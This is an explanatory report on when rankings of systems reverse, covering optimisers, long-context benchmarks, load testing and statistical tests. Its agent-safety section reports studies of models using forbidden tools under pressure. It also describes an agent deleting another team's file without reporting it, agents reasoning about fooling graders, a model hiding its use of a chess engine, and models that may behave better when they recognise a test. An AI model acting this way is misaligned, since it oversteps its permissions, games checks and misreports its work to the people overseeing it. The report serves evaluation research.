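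Comparing model designs requires more tuning at small sizes than at large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried hundreds of randomly chosen settings at each model size in *Small-Scale Experiments*. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. If two teams each try four settings on tiny models, the better design can easily get the worse score.

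Lourie and colleagues found no usable scaling law when they tested 4 or 16 settings per model size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Testing that many settings on small models takes relatively little compute, because one run at a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

### Do faster optimisers stay faster?

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training examples. AdamW has long been the standard choice, but developers of several rival optimisers have claimed that theirs train models up to twice as fast.

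*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It defined speed-up as the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. Many earlier studies had trained AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, so a badly tuned baseline could account for all of another optimizer's claimed speed-up.

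After careful tuning, no rival optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the lead of the best ones, including Muon, had shrunk to about 1.1 times, but they were still ahead. Wen and colleagues predict from fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that is almost six times the size of the largest model they trained.

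They did find reversals as the amount of data grew. Muon was the best optimiser with up to four times the standard 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. The order could also change several times within a single training run, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end and the optimisers respond differently. A half-finished run is therefore a poor test of optimisers, though it can work well for comparing datasets. In *DataDecide*, partly trained models were as useful for choosing datasets as fully trained ones that had used the same compute.

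Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage shrinks. They tuned each optimiser on a 190-million-parameter model, then adjusted two settings for larger models according to each model's width. Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. Without the adjustments, their advantage quickly vanished.

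The two studies' results are closer than their speed-ups make them look. Qiu and colleagues point out that loss may scale only as compute to the power −0.05, in which case a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute. At that rate, speed-ups of 1.1× and 1.4× differ by only 1.2% in loss, a gap that slightly imperfect tuning could cause.

Later results don't settle whether an optimizer's lead shrinks or grows with model size. In *PAN 2* (2026), a mixture of Muon and AdamW beat plain AdamW on image models at all four sizes tested, but its lead in loss fell from 0.010 at 185 million parameters to 0.005 at 1.52 billion. The experimenters chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each point. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a proposed improvement to Muon and found that poor tuning of the baseline explained most of the gain. The small advantage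 that remained grew with model size.

A clearer reversal appears in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a narrower dataset. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), models first trained with Muon did better after fine-tuning when the initial training had used little data. Beyond 2.4 billion tokens, models first trained with AdamW had a lower loss and forgot less of what they had learned before. Larger models needed fewer tokens per parameter for AdamW to overtake Muon. The paper attributes this to two combined trends: as models grow, Muon's lead before fine-tuning shrinks, and its models forget more than AdamW's do. A developer who compared the optimisers only before fine-tuning would miss the reversal.

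The winner can also depend on whether the optimisers get equal data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won all 20 paired comparisons with equal data, but AdamW led on language models with equal time. Muon's calculations took up over half of that time. The study used small models. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which better software kept the extra time per step under 10%.

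### The size of the lead and the distance to the target

Suppose A leads B by m in a small model, and that lead shrinks by c in a large one. The ranking reverses if c is greater than m. A large lead is therefore safer than a small one, but measuring m more precisely gives no information about c. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) makes this point about choosing how many times to repeat training text when developers run short of it.

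With 35-million-parameter models, repeating a set of Wikipedia-derived text 36 times gave a lower loss than repeating it 24 times. The ranking reversed at 80 million parameters, little more than twice the size. At that size, 24 repetitions gave a loss 0.139 lower than 36 did, a large gap compared with the 0.008 between 24 and 16 repetitions. The larger model probably memorises the text sooner and gains less from seeing it again.

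Extrapolating further is riskier because the effects of small errors in a fitted curve grow. The curves for designs P and Q cross at x = 58, but they would cross at about 3,300 if Q's exponent were 0.25 instead of 0.3. An error in the floor matters most at the largest scales. If Q's floor were 2.1 instead of 2, Q would overtake P at about 110, but P would regain the lead somewhere between 10 million and 100 million.

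Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem with real models. They fitted curves to separate samples of small runs, and the curves were similar near the data but gave very different floors. They also compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models. One version applies a stabilising step called normalisation before each layer's main calculations, and the other applies it afterwards. Normalising first worked better over the range of sizes they tested. At much larger sizes, it was predicted to stay ahead if both designs shared a floor, but normalising afterwards was predicted to win eventually if each design had its own.

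They recommend normalising first because it was easier to tune and performed better in the range where the curves are most reliable. This is sensible, since they could not tell from the data which floor was lower.

### Short and long inputs

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested 26 language models on inputs whose length doubled in steps from 8,000 tokens to about a million. It doesn't cover the newest models. Each model has one overall score for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and another for inputs of up to a million. Both scores include the short inputs, but lengths above 128,000 tokens carry about 88% of the weight in the length-dependent part of the second score.

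The 26 models form 325 pairs, and 19 of these change order between the overall score for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and the one for inputs of up to a million. Only one of the 19 pairs has a gap larger than the two models' combined 95% margin of error on both scores. That pair is GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-30B, both run without extended reasoning. GLM-4.7 led by 39.9 to 33.4 on the first score but trailed by 15.8 to 24.5 on the second.

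GLM-4.7 probably fell behind because the longer inputs didn't fit. Its score dropped from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents on growing inputs, lists the model's input limit as 200,000 tokens. When an input is too long for a model, the *ATLAS* software cuts out the middle, while the *LOCA-bench* software keeps only the end. The ranking of models past their limits may depend on which part of the text the evaluator removes.

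Huang and colleagues say the rankings "reshuffle substantially", but most of the changes are between models that were tied on one of the two scores. On inputs up to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.7 points, well within the error. On inputs up to a million tokens, Opus 4.6 comes first by 2.0 points, barely more than the error. GPT-5.2 falls from fourth place to eighth, but it had been tied with all four models that passed it. Its score dropped by over 15 points, so it is a poor choice for very long inputs, but the results don't show that it was better than those four on shorter ones.

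The overall score also hides some reversals, because one of its three parts comes from tests of fixed length and is the same in both rankings. Another part covers the basic skills of finding, combining and reasoning about information in a text. On this part, 24 pairs change order, 7 of them by more than the error in both scores. Four of those seven involve Gemini 3 Flash.

| Model | Basic skills, up to 128,000 tokens | Basic skills, up to a million tokens |
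|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 58.7 ± 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (reasoning) | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 55.9 ± 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5 ± 2.2 | 56.6 ± 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.4 ± 1.8 | 58.4 ± 1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.9 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 2.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash ranks last in the first column and first in the second. Its final leads over GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro barely exceed the error, and among 325 pairs a few leads this small could arise by chance. The reversals against Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are more reliable.

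The shorter test is good enough for a general shortlist. Huang and colleagues found that testing only at 128,000 tokens cost 14.5% as much as testing at the full set of lengths and gave nearly the same overall ranking (correlation 0.977). Only five of the 26 models moved by more than one place. But a developer who wants a model to search million-token archives should test the shortlisted models at that length, since a test at 128,000 tokens could rule out Gemini 3 Flash.

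## Does pressure change which AI agent behaves most safely or reliably?

Pressure can change which agent behaves more safely. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) put twelve models under pressure. Every model became more likely to use a forbidden tool, and about a fifth of the pairs of models switched order in the safety ranking, though the two safest stayed first and second. There is much less evidence about reliability, because the available test with faulty tools and reworded requests compared only two models, and they were effectively tied.

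The stress in these tests comes from the agent's situation, such as a manager demanding results or a tool that keeps failing. A deadline stated in a message doesn't cut off the model's reasoning as a token budget does, and a message about scarce resources doesn't reduce the agent's actual memory or processing power.

### How a pressure test works

The evaluator runs the same task in a neutral version and in versions with increasing pressure. *PropensityBench* gives the agent a task in a simulated workplace and two tools that can complete it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would cause. Both tools are simulated, so using them causes no real harm.

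The safe tool always returns an error, and the software tells the agent that the fault is with the server, not the agent's request. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. In the first round it sees only the task. The software then sends up to twelve messages, each applying more pressure than the last, and allows up to twelve turns after each one. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or finishes the last round without using it.

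Each run applies one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own future, offers of more power, and assurances that fewer people are checking its work. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation (agents copying themselves or gaining resources without permission). Pairing each scenario with each kind of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. A model's score is the share of tasks in which it uses the forbidden tool, with the four areas weighted equally.

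### Twelve models with and without pressure

These are averages over three runs of the whole test, and lower is better. None of the models is current.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Rank without | Rank with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 3 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 4 | 6 |
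| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 5 | 4 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 7 | 7 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 10 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 12 | 10 |

Under pressure, 16 of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve models changed order. Three of these changes don't count as reversals because the two models were too close without pressure. Gemini 2.0 Flash is in eight of the other 13 pairs. It used the forbidden tool half as often as o4-mini without pressure, but five times as often under full pressure. The correlation between the two rankings rises from 0.64 to 0.87 when Gemini 2.0 Flash is excluded, so most of the other models kept roughly the same place.

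Some of the 13 reversals are less certain than others. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash leads GPT-4o by only one percentage point, which a different set of scenarios might remove. Two more reversals involve Qwen 3 8B, whose full-pressure rate is 75.2% in the main results but averages about 70% in the breakdown by area, with large differences between runs. The reversal between GPT-4o and o3-mini is much more certain, because the gap is over 10 points in each direction.

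Sehwag and colleagues also report how many of each model's harmful choices had happened by each message. Multiplying those shares by the final rates shows roughly where the curves cross:

| Model | No pressure | After 1 message | After 3 | After 6 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 31% | 64% | 76% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 49% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 14% | 18% | 30% | 46% |
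| o3-mini | 16% | 18% | 21% | 29% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 8% | 9% | 11% | 14% | 16% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash falls behind both o3-mini and o4-mini after just one mild message. GPT-4o doesn't fall behind o3-mini until about the sixth message, so a test with only one or two levels of pressure would not have shown that reversal.

The same experiment also measured the average pressure level at which each model first used the forbidden tool, counting only runs in which the model used it. GPT-4o ranks best on this measure, with an average of 5.8 compared with 2.5 for o3, but o3 had far more runs in which it never used the tool.

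### What the change in order might mean

The experiment doesn't show that pressure caused the whole rise. An agent has at most 12 turns before the first message and up to 156 by the end, and the safe tool fails throughout. The score is also cumulative, so it can only rise. A model might switch tools after enough errors, regardless of what the messages contain. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could send another group of agents twelve neutral reminders and compare the results.

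The cause of the reversals is uncertain, but on these results o4-mini is still a better choice than Gemini 2.0 Flash for an operator whose agents will face both repeated errors and impatient managers, even though Gemini 2.0 Flash ranks higher without pressure.

Which model ranks safest may depend on the kind of pressure. When the messages offered more power, Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in 7.2% of tasks and o3 in 10.4%. When they described scarce resources, the rates were 17.3% for Claude and 11.9% for o3. Both gaps are larger than the variation between runs, but the first is small, and these two kinds of pressure were picked from six, so the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

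The tool's name also affected the ranking. The rates so far come from tests in which the name made the harm obvious. When the tool had a neutral name but the same explicit warning, o4-mini's rate under full pressure rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, while o3-mini's rose from 33.2% to 50.8%, which made o3-mini the safer model. An evaluator who tested only tools with obviously harmful names would conclude that o4-mini was much safer.

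### Faulty tools and reworded requests

An agent can also fail without breaking any rules, for example when a booking service times out or a customer phrases a request unusually. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested this with 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Software checked the final state of the simulated service, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat, regardless of the steps the agent took.

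Gupta varied two kinds of stress, changes to the requests and tool failures. The requests kept their original wording, had light changes such as synonyms and different date formats, or had heavier changes such as irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The tools either worked normally or failed in roughly 15% to 20% of calls, with timeouts, refusals because of too many requests, or incomplete or outdated data.

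| Wording | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 155 of 160 runs succeeded | 152 of 160 |
| Heavier changes | 141 of 160 | 142 of 160 |

GPT-4o moves from second to first, but it ends one run ahead of Gemini, which initially led by three. Chance could easily explain both leads, so the evidence supports a tie under each condition and a drop of several points for both models. GPT-4o cost 82 times as much to run as Gemini, which is a better reason to choose between them than the change in ranking.

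Gupta doesn't give the two models' separate results with and without tool faults, so the study can't show whether faults change their order. It does compare two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its failures. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, ReAct succeeded in 78 of 80 runs with the original wording and Reflexion in 77. With heavier changes to the wording, the figures were 72 and 69. Tool faults reduced ReAct's success rate by 7.5 percentage points and Reflexion's by 10.

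Gupta concludes that the simpler design, ReAct, copes better with stress than Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, but a difference of that size could be chance. Even if the difference is real, ReAct was ahead throughout, so stress would have widened its lead, not reversed the ranking.

Settling the question for models would require published success rates for each model with and without faults, measured on the same tasks with the same sequence of faults. The test would also have to be much larger. When success rates are near 90%, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points requires about 560 runs per model in each condition, though a paired comparison may need fewer.

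### Cheating rates from a single setting

The AI security company Gray Swan launched a more current ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

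The tracker ranks 20 models by a single cheating rate, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, each variant of a scenario runs five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An overall average can't show whether two models would swap ranks as pressure rises. To test this, Gray Swan would need to run the same scenarios at several levels of pressure and publish each model's rate at each level.

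*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. *PropensityBench* results partly support this. All four models with rates above 30% without pressure exceeded 66% with it. But the five models that started below 5% ended between 10.5% and 77.8%, so a low rate without pressure was little reassurance. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is therefore good evidence about how it behaves on ordinary tasks, but much weaker evidence about how it behaves under pressure.

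Harder tasks may have a similar effect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that need several tool calls and leave room for shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. Harder tasks could therefore reveal differences between models that had looked equally honest, but this isn't evidence that any two models swap ranks.

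Other agents can also create pressure. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether the model that is most honest alone is also the most honest in a group.

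### Do the models know it is a test?

The main objection to all these rankings is that a model may recognise an artificial situation and behave differently. *Stated values, revealed habits*, an essay on measuring AI behaviour, explains that this matters more in tests of behaviour than in tests of ability. A model that knows its honesty is being tested can get a better score by behaving better than usual, whereas knowing that a mathematics problem is part of a test doesn't help a model solve it.

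Recognising tests could reverse a ranking even if it always improved behaviour. Suppose agent A would misbehave in 30% of real situations and agent B in 15%. If A recognises 80% of tests and B recognises 20%, and both behave perfectly in the tests they recognise, A's measured rate is 6% and B's is 12%, so A ranks as safer even though it would misbehave twice as often in real situations.

*PropensityBench* is open to this objection, since a safe tool that never works and increasingly urgent messages may look contrived. But treating the situation as fiction could also make a model more likely to use the forbidden tool, since no real harm would result. Sehwag and colleagues used four of the tested models to write and check the scenarios, which may have made the scenarios more familiar to those models. The four include both o3, the safest model under full pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least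 safe, so there is no obvious bias in one direction.

One reply is that models often misbehave even when they know they are being tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes agents that reason explicitly about how to fool the program grading them. In an experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), the instructions told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being evaluated on its own chess ability. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer.

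Hoang then added a definition of "own ability" that told the model to rely on its own thinking, and the model didn't use the engine in any of five games. The difference is too large to be chance. Some apparent cheating may therefore come from unclear instructions, although the definition may also have made the purpose of the test more obvious. Unclear instructions are less of a problem in *PropensityBench*, because its instructions explicitly forbid the harmful tool, and when asked, the models said in over 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use it.

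The messages about reduced oversight are another partial check on whether models behaved well only because they thought someone was watching. If they did, assurances that nobody was watching should have made them behave worse. GPT-4o did have its highest rate under this kind of pressure, at 55.2%, but o3 had its lowest, at 8.5%. This doesn't prove that o3 would behave as well unobserved, because a model that suspects a test has little reason to believe such assurances.

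Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, including 622 destructive actions and 217 cases of reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. Even so, they give us reason to doubt that misbehaviour occurs only in contrived tests. We can't use them to rank models, because a popular model will attract more complaints and nobody knows how many tasks each model performed without incident. A fair ranking would need those task counts and a record of how much pressure the agent was under in each task.

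## How can a real reversal be told from noise or a measurement fault?

A reversal is probably real if the test delivered the intended load, both systems received the same work, and each system's lead is too large to be chance. These conditions are hardest to meet near capacity, because delays vary much more between runs and the software that sends the requests can become overloaded and record its own delay as the server's.

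### Noise grows as a server fills up

A ten-minute test measures response times much more precisely on a quiet server than on a busy one. At 50% utilisation, the queue empties every few requests, so the test includes hundreds of nearly independent stretches. At 95%, one clump of arrivals can delay hundreds of requests in a row, and their response times mostly reflect that one clump.

The effect has an exact formula for the single-server queue with random arrivals. Henderson and Meyn (2020), in *Variance Reduction in Simulation of Multiclass Processing Networks*, describe the noise with a variance constant, σ². When someone averages the number of requests in the system over a run of length T, the variance of that average is about σ²/T. Their solution for this queue leads to σ² = 2ρ(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)⁴, with time measured in average service times. The true average is ρ/(1 − ρ), and dividing σ²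 by its square gives

r = 2(1 + ρ) / (ρ(1 − ρ)²)

A run lasting r/ε² service times then has a standard error of ε times the average. The table applies this to a server that takes 0.1 seconds per request.

| Utilisation | r | Run needed for a 95% margin of ±10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 422 | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 1,642 | 17.5 hours |
| 99% | 40,202 | 18 days |

Whitt (1989), in *Planning Queueing Simulations*, developed formulas of this kind so that researchers could estimate run lengths before collecting data and decide whether to run an experiment at all. According to Rossetti and Delaney (1995), in *Control of Initialization Bias in Queueing Simulations Using Queueing Approximations*, Whitt's answer for this queue at 90% utilisation and an error of 1% was "13,500,00" observations, presumably a misprint for 13.5 million. The formula above gives a similar figure, 14.6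 million requests for 95% confidence. *Monte Carlo Estimation of the Mean Queue Size* found the same growth near capacity, in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)², for queues with other patterns of arrivals.

Noise increases near capacity, but some comparisons there are still feasible because real gaps can grow too, as they did between the two servers whose capacities differed by 5%. If one system is instead 10% faster at every load, showing this at 95% utilisation takes a run about 68 times as long as at 50%.

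The usual mistake is to treat every request as an independent measurement. In ten minutes at 90% utilisation, the server in the table handles about 5,400 requests, but these give only as much information about the average queue as about 16 independent snapshots. A margin of error based on 5,400 is therefore about 18 times too narrow. It could make two tied systems look clearly different, and a second test could reverse their order just as clearly. It is safer to repeat the whole test with different random arrivals and see how much the run averages vary.

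In a simulation, the experimenter can also remove some of the noise by calculation. Henderson and Meyn subtract a correction that averages zero but rises and falls with the noise, which cancels part of the noise. In the single-server queue, the correction cancels all of it. In larger networks, one version of the correction works well at light and moderate load and another at heavy load. The method requires the arrival and service rates, so it is useful for comparing dispatching rules in a simulated factory but much less useful for testing a real server.

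### Runs that start empty or stop early

Most tests begin with an idle server, so the first requests find no queue and the average wait comes out too low. When Rossetti and Delaney ran a single-server queue 30 times with 10,000 customers each, the average wait was 14.85 time units, with a 95% interval from 14.75 to 14.95, although the true value was 16.2. They attributed the difference to the empty start.

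The paper's explanation, that the runs started empty, probably accounts for only a small part of the 8% shortfall. Starting empty lowers the average number of requests over a run of T service times by about ρ/((1 − ρ)³T), where ρ is utilisation. If utilisation was 90%, as in most of the paper's experiments, this is about 1% in runs of this length. The standard error of an average over 30 such runs is about 4%, so most of the shortfall was probably chance, and the interval was roughly ten times too narrow.

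Discarding the start of a run helps reduce bias in the average but can make the confidence interval less reliable, and a test for a reversal depends on both. Rossetti and Delaney tried rules that choose how much to discard by balancing bias against noise, using a theoretical estimate in place of the unknown true average. On queues with several servers, the rules reduced the bias in 83% of cases. But their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 63% of the time, compared with 87% when nothing was discarded.

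Language-model servers have a further start-up problem. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, points out that an engine performs unusually well before its KV cache fills, because it never interrupts a request for lack of memory and a larger share of each prompt is already cached than will be later. Liu calls results from this period "honeymoon numbers".

The time a cache takes to fill depends on the server. Suppose a large server has 600 gigabytes free for its cache and each request adds half a gigabyte of new text. At one request a second, the cache takes 20 minutes to fill. A ten-minute test would miss any difference in how two engines perform with a full cache, and might rank the worse one first. Liu gives no measurements of this effect, but the cache thrashing in the XPerf experiments suggests it could be large.

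Above capacity, where the backlog never stops growing, no warm-up period is long enough.

### Load generators that fall behind

A load generator, the program that sends the test requests and times the answers, has a capacity limit of its own. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, tested several generators on a simulated server that returns tokens with almost no delay, so any substantial delay in the results came from the generator.

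In one test, each load generator was set to send 1,000 requests a second, but vLLM Bench sent only 146 and Inference X only 443. Both run as a single Python process, which can effectively use only one processor core. Each answer had 200 tokens, so at the full rate that process would have had to handle 200,000 tokens a second. Tokens it can't handle immediately wait in a queue inside the generator, which records their arrival time only when it processes them. This makes the server look slower than it is. Single-process generators added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds of false delay.

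Inference Perf, which divides the work among several processes, reached 1,000 requests a second and added 0.63 milliseconds. Chandrasekar and Kramberger propose this tool, so an independent comparison would be useful. On a weak machine with two shared virtual processors, it sent only 65 requests a second against a target of 100, while the single-process tool sent 39.

This fault can produce a false ranking. Suppose two companies have identical servers, but one tests with vLLM Bench and the other with Inference X. At 10 requests a second the servers tie, but at a target of 1,000 one seems to have three times the throughput of the other. Testing both servers with the same tool avoids the false ranking but may hide a real difference. If one server can handle 500 requests a second and the other 900, both could appear to level off at about 443 in Inference X.

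The tools may not report that they have fallen behind the intended request rate, but the test will take longer than it should. Sending 60,000 requests takes one minute at 1,000 a second, but almost seven minutes at 146 a second. The comparison of vLLM and SGLang on a single processor used at most 6 requests a second, so this problem is unlikely to have affected it.

Two generators may also send different work even when their settings look the same. Chandrasekar and Kramberger found that two tools using the same public set of prompts differed by 50% in input tokens processed, because tools shorten and select prompts differently. Throughput on identical hardware was 21% higher when the model always chose the most likely next token than when it chose with some randomness. Either difference is larger than the gap between many competing systems.

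### Tests that slow down with the server

In a closed-loop test, each simulated user waits for an answer before sending the next request. In an open-loop test, requests arrive on a schedule, whether or not the server has answered the earlier ones. An overloaded server therefore receives fewer requests in a closed-loop test, and Liu warns that this makes its slowest response times look healthy.

Systems A and B from the first worked example show how much this matters. A can handle 10 requests a second, and B can handle 12 but adds a fixed delay.

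| Test | Mean time, A | Mean time, B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, 2 users | 0.20 s | 0.22 s |
| Closed loop, 3 users | 0.30 s | 0.27 s |
| Closed loop, 20 users | 2.0 s | 1.7 s |
| Open loop, 11 requests a second, after ten minutes | about 60 s | 1.1 s |

The closed-loop test detects the reversal, between two and three users, but it doesn't show how badly A fails when requests keep arriving faster than it can serve them. With 20 users, A never has more than 20 requests at once, so its mean time stays at 2 seconds however long the test lasts. In the open-loop test, the backlog grows by one request every second and reaches 600 after ten minutes.

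The closed-loop test also gives the systems different request rates. With 20 users, A handles 10 requests a second and B handles 12, so B performs better under a heavier load.

Liu would require open-loop tests for all capacity claims. That is right for a public service, where thousands of people send requests without knowing how busy the server is. But if the users are 20 programs that each wait for an answer before sending another request, a closed-loop test is the realistic choice. Services for AI agents often combine both patterns, because new jobs arrive on their own schedule but each agent waits for an answer before making its next call.

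According to Chandrasekar and Kramberger, many modern load generators now use closed-loop testing, where the user sets only the number of simultaneous requests, because the tools couldn't reliably reach a target request rate. This keeps the generator from becoming overloaded, but the evaluator can no longer see how the server behaves under overload.

### One run is not enough

Agents' scores are noisy even when nothing is overloaded. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with 20 attempts at each of the 500 tasks for every combination of three models and two harnesses. The spread between single-run scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and standard deviations were above 1.5 points even with the models' random choice of words turned off. Two runs of the same agent usually diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. A small early difference, such as opening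 a different file first, can lead to a different way of solving the task.

If each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between single runs of two agents has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Two equally good agents would then differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise. If each agent's score were averaged over five runs, equally good agents would differ by more than about 1.9 points one time in twenty.

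Repeated runs show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but the other might do better on a different 500, and only testing on more tasks reduces that uncertainty.

Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, measured how well a single trial ranks models. They gave 20 reasoning models 80 attempts at each of 120 competition mathematics problems, 30 from each of four contests. They ranked the models by average score over all 80 attempts and used this ranking as the reference. They then ranked the models from one attempt per problem and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for an identical order and −1 for an exactly reversed one.

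With all 120 problems, the average τ was 0.865, so about 13 of the 190 pairs of models were in the wrong order, assuming no ties. With only the 30 problems from the hardest contest, τ was 0.79 and about 20 pairs were in the wrong order. An evaluator who ran these models once under each of two conditions could therefore see a dozen or more reversals even if the conditions made no difference.

Hariri and colleagues also compared 72 methods of turning the results into a ranking. With all 80 attempts, most gave nearly the same order as the simple average, so the choice of method matters little once there is enough data. Adding one attempt made without random word choice reduced the noise in single-trial rankings by 16% to 52%. But it can also bias the ranking, and with all 120 problems it lowered the agreement with the reference from 0.865 to 0.786.

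No single number of trials is enough for every ranking, because close models need many more than distant ones. Let M be the number of problems, d the true gap between two models and v the average of p(1 − p), where p is a model's chance of solving a given problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level, each model needs about

N = 15.7v / (Md²)

attempts per problem. With 30 problems and v = 0.15, a gap of 10 points takes 8 attempts, a gap of 5 points takes 32 and a gap of 2 points takes 196. So even 80 attempts would often fail to separate two models that are 2 points apart.

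### A worked test on 500 tasks

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 500 tasks once at light load and once at heavy load, with these results:

| Tasks solved by | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 290 | 200 |
| Only A | 60 | 35 |
| Only B | 30 | 60 |
| Neither | 120 | 205 |
| A's score | 70% | 47% |
| B's score | 64% | 52% |

McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the agents disagree. If A and B were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to go to one as to the other, like a coin toss. Let b be the number that only A solved and c the number that only B solved. The test statistic is

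z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. At light load z = 30/√90, or 3.2, which chance would produce about twice in a thousand tests. At heavy load z = −25/√95, or −2.6, with a probability of about 1%. A is significantly ahead in the first test and B in the second, so this is a reversal.

If, at heavy load, A had solved 42 tasks that B missed and B had solved 53 that A missed, z would be −1.1. B would still have the higher score, but the data would support only the conclusion that A's lead had become a tie.

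The test must use the paired results. Someone with only the four percentages would have to treat them as scores on separate sets of tasks, which would make the light-load lead barely significant (z = 2.0) and the heavy-load lead not significant (z = −1.6). The unpaired test allows for the chance that one agent got easier tasks, which can't happen when both get the same ones. With separate sets, each agent would need about two and a half times as many tasks to match the paired test's precision.

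Requiring both leads to be significant protects well against false alarms if the evaluator chose the two conditions in advance. If the agents are really tied under both conditions, the test will show a reversal about once in 800 attempts. But it also misses more real reversals. If each lead has an 80% chance of reaching significance, both will do so only 64% of the time.

If two agents each attempt 500 tasks five times, it is better to average each agent's attempts on each task and treat the 500 differences between the agents' averages as the data. Hariri and colleagues instead count how often one model succeeds and another fails across every problem and attempt, which gives the counts that McNemar's test needs. Pooling the attempts this way would give 2,500 comparisons, but they would not be independent, because an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

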